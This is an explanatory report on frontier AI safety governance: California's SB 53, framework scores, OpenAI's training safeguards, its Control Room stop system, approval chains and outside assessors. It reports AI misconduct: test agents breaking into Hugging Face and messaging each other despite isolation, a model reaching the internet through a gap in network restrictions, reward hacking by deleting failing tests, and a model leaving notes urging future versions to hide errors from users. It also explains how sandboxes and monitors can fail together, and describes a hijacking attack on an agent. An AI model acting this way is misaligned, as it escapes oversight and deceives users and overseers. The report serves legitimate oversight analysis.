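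California requires developers to publish a report but requires less reasoning in it. *California SB 53* (2025), archived online by AGORA, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use.

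A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework

A system card that contains all this counts as the transparency report. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

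A developer could satisfy these rules by summarising its tests and their results, without arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code requires that argument but lets the developer make it privately to a regulator.

In California, the Attorney General handles enforcement and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. How much detail a framework must contain is also unsettled. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues count this among the early choices that will shape how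 California manages AI risks for years.

### A system card read as a safety case

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had addressed the matter in the model's system card, and Fortune (2026) reported its reasoning. Readers can compare that passage of the system card with the parts of a safety case.

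The claim is that the model did not need the extra safeguards. The explicit argument is that a model needs them only if it combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that this model lacks that autonomy. The evidence is that the model did not show such autonomy in OpenAI's testing.

The Midas Project disputed the argument but not the evidence. Its objection is an undercutting defeater, because the model might need the safeguards even if it lacks autonomy. The framework's text gives the objection some support. In its table of thresholds, the column of required safeguards lists protection against misaligned models when a company-wide or similarly large internal deployment involves high cyber ability, without reference to autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy are in the neighbouring column, which describes the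 risk. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had clarified the wording in the system card, which is also where it reported that it had followed the rule.

OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex is weakest on the conditions under which it stays valid. It holds only as long as the model lacks autonomy, and users may build tools that let the model work alone for longer. Under OpenAI's own framework, any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A safety case would therefore need to state which new tools or test results would reopen the question. It would also need a broader main claim, because OpenAI's argument, if correct, shows only that a particular rule did not apply to the model, not that the model was safe to release.

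### Scoring the frameworks

The quality of these documents depends partly on the frameworks behind them. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the largest risk it is willing to accept. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment, and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked all the results.

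| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

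The last row shows what a company could score by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without devising new commitments. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries offer models to copy.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Unless a company has said how much risk is acceptable, a reviewer can't tell whether the evidence in its safety case is good enough.

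The scores measure what companies have written, not how safely they behave. A company with a short framework scores badly even if its internal practices are careful, and detailed promises earn a high score even if the company breaks them. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. Assessments that look at more than frameworks produce different rankings. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

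The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose both connections and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check them. Some scores are already out of date. Anthropic's, for instance, is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

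### Late and missing documents

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and published one about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release had been experimental. On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which covers every frontier model it plans to release. In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model.

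xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although it had committed itself to sharing test results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. A card followed in August. They also found that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and that the final version, published after the release, no longer contained those thresholds. Six other companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, including Mistral AI, had not published one at all.

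SB 53 now limits the first two excuses. A developer can't delay its report by calling a release experimental, unless it gives outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model. Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on the computing power used to train it, though outsiders often can't check that figure.

The dispute in 2026 has been about omissions from the documents. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 again (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any major model since adopting its second framework in May. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September all lacked them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness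 Framework instead.

The omission may make little difference for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the second framework defines its upper two tiers in nearly the same words as the "High" and "Critical" thresholds. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber, so a reader can work out that it belongs in tier 3. The omission is harder to excuse for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. OpenAI states in the second framework that it estimates the probability and severity of this risk. If it did so for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment by the day of release. If it didn't, it failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 also forbids.

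## Safety cases for training and internal use

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The newsletter aicentral reported in *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safety systems for the test, and that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers.

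The unreleased model had taken part in a real attack before anyone had to decide whether to release it, so a safety case written for that decision would have come too late. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed tests in which their models got into real organisations' systems. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that a safety case could inform decisions about internal deployment, but the July agents had not yet reached that stage.

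### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped training twice in the next three months. In August it paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on models it planned to release. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks and software called a grader rewards the successful attempts. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* attributes the pause to the July attack and to tests suggesting that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

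OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring that summer, but on 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The new monitoring during development also adds about 20% to the computing power needed, according to eWeek. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers. OpenAI has also cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common industry standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, by six weeks for its new advanced models, but said the decision had nothing to do with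 safety incidents, as the Greek site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### The September guidelines

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run may go ahead. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It concedes that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. As The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only RL, not internal use or release.

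Suppose a team wants to train a model to repair software by rewarding it when the repaired program passes a set of tests. In a few tasks, the model can also earn the reward by deleting the failing test. This is called reward hacking, and a model that is rewarded for it may learn to cheat elsewhere too.

The guidelines begin with technical safeguards against this kind of training. AI agents and people check the tasks for flaws, and the team adjusts the grader to penalise attempts to exploit them. The grader must not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Otherwise, the model might learn to write innocent reasoning while still cheating, and monitors would lose evidence. The team also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets limits beyond which the work must stop.

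Next, the team contains the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Before relying on the sandbox, the team tests it by letting partly trained versions of the model attack it, after analysing whether the test itself is safe. The team also attacks every service that the model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. It records what the agents do in logs that nobody can edit later.

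Monitors then watch the run as it happens. OpenAI wants them to have high recall, meaning they catch most misbehaviour, though this usually causes more false alarms. A priority alert goes to a person on call. If nobody acknowledges it within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

### Dissent, approval and pausing

Once the safety case for the run is ready, a colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of this part of the guidelines. OpenAI links the dissent to the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a project has already failed and ask how it happened. In the software example, the colleague might imagine that after three weeks the model has learned to fake its test results, and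 ask which safeguard would have detected this.

This comes closer to the search for defeaters than anything in OpenAI's older framework. But it is weaker than the independent "risk case" that Clymer et al. proposed, because the colleague works for the same company and may also want the model finished.

The case and the dissent then go to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. A senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance review. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold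 them all.

The guidelines also cover whether the account of residual risk is complete. Completeness is hard to establish because a list can include only risks that somebody has thought of. For instance, a safety case that treated the July agents as isolated would have omitted the risk that hundreds of them would cooperate. thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's habit of enumerating risks.

Approval can lapse if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. OpenAI must then immediately begin its plan for pausing every affected run. For the software team, a hole in the sandbox would therefore pause the run even if the model had never used the hole. OpenAI also wants to be able to return to an earlier version of the model.

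After a serious incident, investigators try to find out what in the training caused the behaviour. They can repeat part of the training with one ingredient removed, or rerun the model from the same point to see how often it repeats the behaviour. Employees can apply for the original records and samples of the misaligned model's output. OpenAI says it should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings when the investigation ends. It had already adopted a disclosure policy on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

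thezvi would have OpenAI treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right for a safety case that relies on the model's good behaviour. If the software model tries to leave its sandbox and fails, the sandbox has passed a test, but the claim that the model is trustworthy has not.

### Three stages and their protections

On 18 November OpenAI described how it manages a model throughout its life cycle, not just during RL. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. Each review considers whether the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and access. Some protections matter more at some stages than at others.

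During research, OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Sandboxes limit what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a barrier around the whole cluster blocks access to the internet. OpenAI considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for now. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of this system or to contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

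In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. They may give it access to the internet, their chat channels, and the company's code and infrastructure, so a sandbox offers less protection. OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), limits built into the surrounding systems, and live monitoring. It monitors every internal deployment in which the model uses tools. The main dangers IT之家 lists are that a model gets around security restrictions, leaks data or sends sensitive information to the wrong place.

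In external deployment, the model becomes available to outside people and organisations. Alignment and controls on the surrounding system carry more weight here too.

As a model gains access through this sequence, OpenAI depends more on its alignment, which is hard to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges that each falls short in some way. Fixed tests, for instance, may be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use if the model recognises them as tests. Before internal deployment, reviewers have to decide whether such evidence justifies giving the model more access, and a mistake could expose the company's own code and infrastructure.

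### What is already in force

The clearest rule in force applies to research jobs in which a model works as an agent. Researchers must link every such job to an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI enforces decisions to stop jobs through a system called Control Room, which it had already installed across its research infrastructure when it announced the system on 9 November.

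When a researcher starts a job, Control Room issues it an ID. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room marks the ID as terminated and refuses further requests. The model's output ends within 35 seconds, a delay that OpenAI is trying to reduce to zero. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests.

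OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. A team therefore can't disable it by forgetting a line of code. But Control Room only carries out a decision to stop, so it doesn't help if the monitors miss the problem or if the harm takes less than 35 seconds.

OpenAI says it also currently conducts the safety reviews between stages and monitors internal tools. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, outside assessors have begun work that OpenAI describes as "complementing our safety cases". The status of the September guidelines is less clear because, when OpenAI published them, it was still putting them into practice, expected to revise them, and had not finished the framework that would turn them into rules.

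The term "safety case" is confusing here because OpenAI used it in September for an ideal and later for a document that each agentic research job must have. OpenAI is unlikely to have solved the problems it described in the six weeks between the two uses, so the approved documents are probably less demanding than the ideal.

OpenAI's formal frameworks are more limited. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's framework for regulators covers externally deployed models, but covers models used internally only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. This second framework is the one OpenAI publishes to comply with California's SB 53, so the law may not bind OpenAI to its September guidelines.

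On 30 November OpenAI proposed a broader plan, under which all developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed levels of capability. At the first level, they would need to show that they can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

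### Internal use at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on periodic reports and its leaders' judgement. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, large advances in capability must pass review by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Because an advance in capability triggers this review, it could apply to a model that only employees use. The Risk Reports, which include reviews of past decisions, appear every three to six months, so without a separate review beforehand, employees could use a new model for months before a report covered it.

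Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to a safety case on one point, because it required an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison of company policies on the LessWrong forum, quotes this requirement and explains that the case had to identify the most immediate risks and show how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The new policy also emphasises strong arguments, but thezvi thinks its flexibility leaves outsiders relying mainly on trust.

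Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal purposes has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. None of these adds binding provisions on internal deployment to the framework, though they may show good intentions.

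At Google DeepMind, test results can also trigger a review before release. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan, according to the 2025 policy quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*. The plan might let employees keep using the model in the meantime, so approving the plan is not quite the same as approving that use.

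Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI looked at how all three companies supervise AI agents that write their code. They found no publicly named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model, as Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports. One named role could approve temporary use before an audit was complete, but they found no named role responsible for ending that use. Someone inside the companies may well have these powers without being publicly named. OpenAI's September guidelines have since named people who can veto a training run, though not a model's internal use.

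The same researchers describe why review before internal use matters. OpenAI was checking about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but with a delay of roughly 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week. A warning could therefore arrive after a colleague had accepted the agent's code. The problem gets worse when a company introduces a new model, because the monitors still apply rules written for the old one.

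### Controls without an argument

Most of OpenAI's guidelines describe controls, which are not a safety case on their own. A developer could implement them all without saying how much risk is acceptable or why the controls bring the risk below that level.

Suppose agents try to leave a sandbox 2,000 times during a training run. The sandbox stops 99% of the attempts, and monitors catch 95% of the remaining 20 in time, so one succeeds unnoticed. But if the attempts that defeat the sandbox are the same kind that monitors tend to miss, all 20 could succeed. The same list of controls could lead to either outcome, so the developer needs an argument about how the controls fail together and a reason to think that one escape, or 20, would be tolerable.

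thezvi doubts that carrying out every item on OpenAI's list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He nevertheless thinks full implementation would be a great improvement on current practice, and that OpenAI deserves credit for trying. OpenAI's own reply is in effect a concession: it calls the guidelines initial, asks for feedback and says that it is still working towards safety cases. This is a reasonable defence of adopting the controls early, since a sandbox can prevent harm before anyone has finished the argument for it. It is a weaker defence of approving a run as though the argument were complete.

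An earlier complaint was that the remedies proposed after July covered audits and legal duties but neglected the engineering that had failed. aicentral quoted security researcher Dan Guido, who called the July incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI's guidelines, published about two weeks later, partly address this complaint by covering sandboxes, monitoring and automatic pauses in some detail.

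David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, made a different criticism when he resigned. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that people need to look beyond particular rules and laws to the culture of AI companies. A written dissent, for example, is useful only if the colleague feels free to say a run should not go ahead and leaders are willing to listen. OpenAI tries to encourage this by making safety part of the responsible leader's performance review, though the same leader is presumably also expected to deliver the model.

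## Who approves a release and who checks them

Between testing and launch, every developer has people who recommend whether to release, people who decide, and people who can reverse the decision. A colleague's written dissent stops a release only if someone with the power to stop it agrees. One way to assess this arrangement is to ask whether it includes anyone who can stop the release and whose job doesn't depend on shipping it. A product manager doesn't qualify, and neither does a safety researcher whose manager can overrule her. In the footbridge example, the town's chief engineer qualifies if the council can't dismiss him for keeping the bridge closed during the festival.

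### OpenAI

After reading a Safeguards Report, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and suggest fixes. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows leadership to decide on a release without the committee, so the committee can't "filibuster" by withholding its advice. Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the committee. OpenAI wants the short terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but they also make it easy to drop a member who objects too often. Leadership also decides on proposed changes to the framework, and the committee only makes recommendations. One advantage of this arrangement is that everyone knows who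 is responsible for the decision.

OpenAI's board oversees the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened this check in 2025, when they obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, considers the most important concession to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they make decisions about safety and security. A director therefore may not vote for a risky release because investors want it. The agreements also confirm that the safety committee can halt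 a release.

OpenAI's approval chain therefore includes people who pass the test, but they come last. The framework gives them "visibility into processes" but doesn't require their consent before each launch. If they learn of a problem after a launch, they can have the model withdrawn, but they can't undo what people have already done with it.

The September guidelines let the head of safety veto a training run, but the Preparedness Framework gives the same person no veto over the release of the finished model.

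OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, and the group's decision and reasoning. It makes no such promise about leadership's reasons for rejecting a recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its reasons for going ahead, but it could do so without mentioning that the group had disagreed. Employees might learn of the disagreement, since they can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation.

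The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the committee. This would help only if someone outside leadership also appointed the members, because a chief executive who couldn't overrule the committee could still choose people who were unlikely to say no.

### The preparedness team

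The committee depends on others for its evidence, and in August 2026 a dispute arose over who was producing it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

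An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin had written her own story without asking OpenAI for comment. She added the denial to it and conceded that she should have asked.

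In both accounts, specialists work on separate subjects. The accounts differ mainly on whether those specialists still make up a team. Constantin worries that no single team now has a full view of a model's risks. If a model were fairly good at both hacking and working alone, each specialist might consider it safe even though the combination was dangerous. OpenAI's answer, in effect, is that Jain has that full view.

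The reorganisation did not change who may approve a release, since the framework gives that power to leadership. But it coincided with turnover among the people who inform the decision. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief and the chief futurist had recently left.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of applying the policy, decided whether to release a model. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. He knew the models well, but as a co-founder he was unlikely to be indifferent to whether they were released.

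Under the current version, much the same people review large advances in capability. A stricter rule applies when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both approve such a decision. For example, if a rival's model already helps novices write malware, Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar model would add only slightly to the danger, even if the total danger was high.

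The rule is useful because a company in a race will be tempted to argue that "others are doing it anyway." It also gives a veto to people who pass the test, since the trustees own no shares in Anthropic. Its founders designed the Trust to elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. None of the three companies has clearly given a comparable veto to anyone else outside management. But the veto depends on how Anthropic describes its reasoning. If management concludes that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, the decision doesn't rest on marginal risk and the rule doesn't apply.

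Some people have doubted the Trust from the start. Under its original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* predicted that the Trust would not be a meaningful check in practice, and also thought that the board had more freedom than Anthropic's general counsel seemed to believe. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could dismiss the chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court if they had weighed the public interest through a reasonable process, so the outcome would depend on whether they were willing to use that power.

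The new policy also gives the trustees less to enforce. As thezvi reports, Nathan Calvin objects that it abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. A trustee who wanted to block a release could point to a broken rule under the old policy, but would now more often have to argue that management had misjudged the risk.

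Anthropic records more of its reasoning than OpenAI promises to. Its Risk Reports give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models, and METR has reviewed some of the ratings in them. GovAI points out that Anthropic can also use the reports to declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and proceed anyway. Its approval of a release therefore does not necessarily mean that it considers the overall risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) also gives the trustees the closing pages of its annual *Public Benefit Report* for public comments of their own.

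### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework does not always specify which governance body is the "appropriate" one. Its 2025 version mentions three bodies that might approve a response plan: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a trust and compliance council at Google, the parent company. A governance body must also find the safety case adequate before general release.

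This is stronger on paper than OpenAI's arrangement, because the body approves the safety case rather than advising on it. However, the Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which body, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. It recommends a clear decision-maker, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

Outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind passes the test unless the company publishes who sits on each of its councils, who appoints them and what happens when they refuse to approve a release. One of the councils may have a real veto and may have used it. But without those details, even if outsiders knew that a council had never blocked a release, they couldn't tell whether it had lacked a reason to or the power to.

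### What the index measured

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+, while xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The overall grades of the top three were C+, C and C.

Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns the company's structure and mandate, so the grade is a limited measure of how companies make release decisions. Anthropic's B doesn't show that the experts thought its Trust could stop a release. The experts graded the rules for managing risk separately, under safety frameworks, and gave the three companies B−, C+ and C. They also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how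 much the approval rules counted.

In its written findings, the index concludes that the frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority and independent audits, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to the release decision. All this evidence predates the July attack.

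### Outside testers

Outside testers depend less on a launch than anyone on the company's staff, but they don't decide whether it happens. OpenAI describes its agreements with Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as voluntary. AISI can advise a developer and publish research, but it can't block a release, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests.

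The advice can still be valuable. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers found two new security holes that at first looked useless because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the holes with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI had early access to the product, but it did this testing on the released version.

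Private testers have no veto either. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had examined both. Its *Scheming research* records that the OpenAI model was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research in tests and outperformed people on those tests. For the Anthropic model, Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". Anthropic could still release the model because it did not need Apollo's approval.

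### Assessors inside OpenAI

Testing a nearly finished model does not cover its training or its use inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* notes that the idea came from Anthropic but OpenAI seems to have acted on it first.

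| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own monitors missed | Chooses its own priorities within that run; a second study, of the monitors, is not yet settled |
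| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; may not publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms give the most detail on how such an arrangement works. Its team will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining control, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Any of these could be part of a safety case. There is reason to check them because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training advising its future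 versions to hide errors from users.

Apollo will see relevant code, training data and records of the models' reasoning, and can put its own questions to unfinished versions. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would endanger security or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is embarrassing. On the same principle, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details before publication, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect those conclusions.

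The rule on conversations is stricter. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alert during a training run, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

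None of the four can block a release. They can advise OpenAI and, within these limits, tell the public what they found.

### How close to an employee

Many researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. This would make it very hard for an employee to report a problem discreetly.

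OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true of the models, but the complaints are mostly about the scope of each study and access to people.

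Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI, but its information about the terms it criticises comes largely from OpenAI and the assessors. For instance, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

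OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. All three now say the company is retreating from Altman's promise, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it. Former employees may have grievances, and OpenAI may have had grounds to fire them, but thezvi suspects the firings will make the remaining staff more cautious about talking to assessors.

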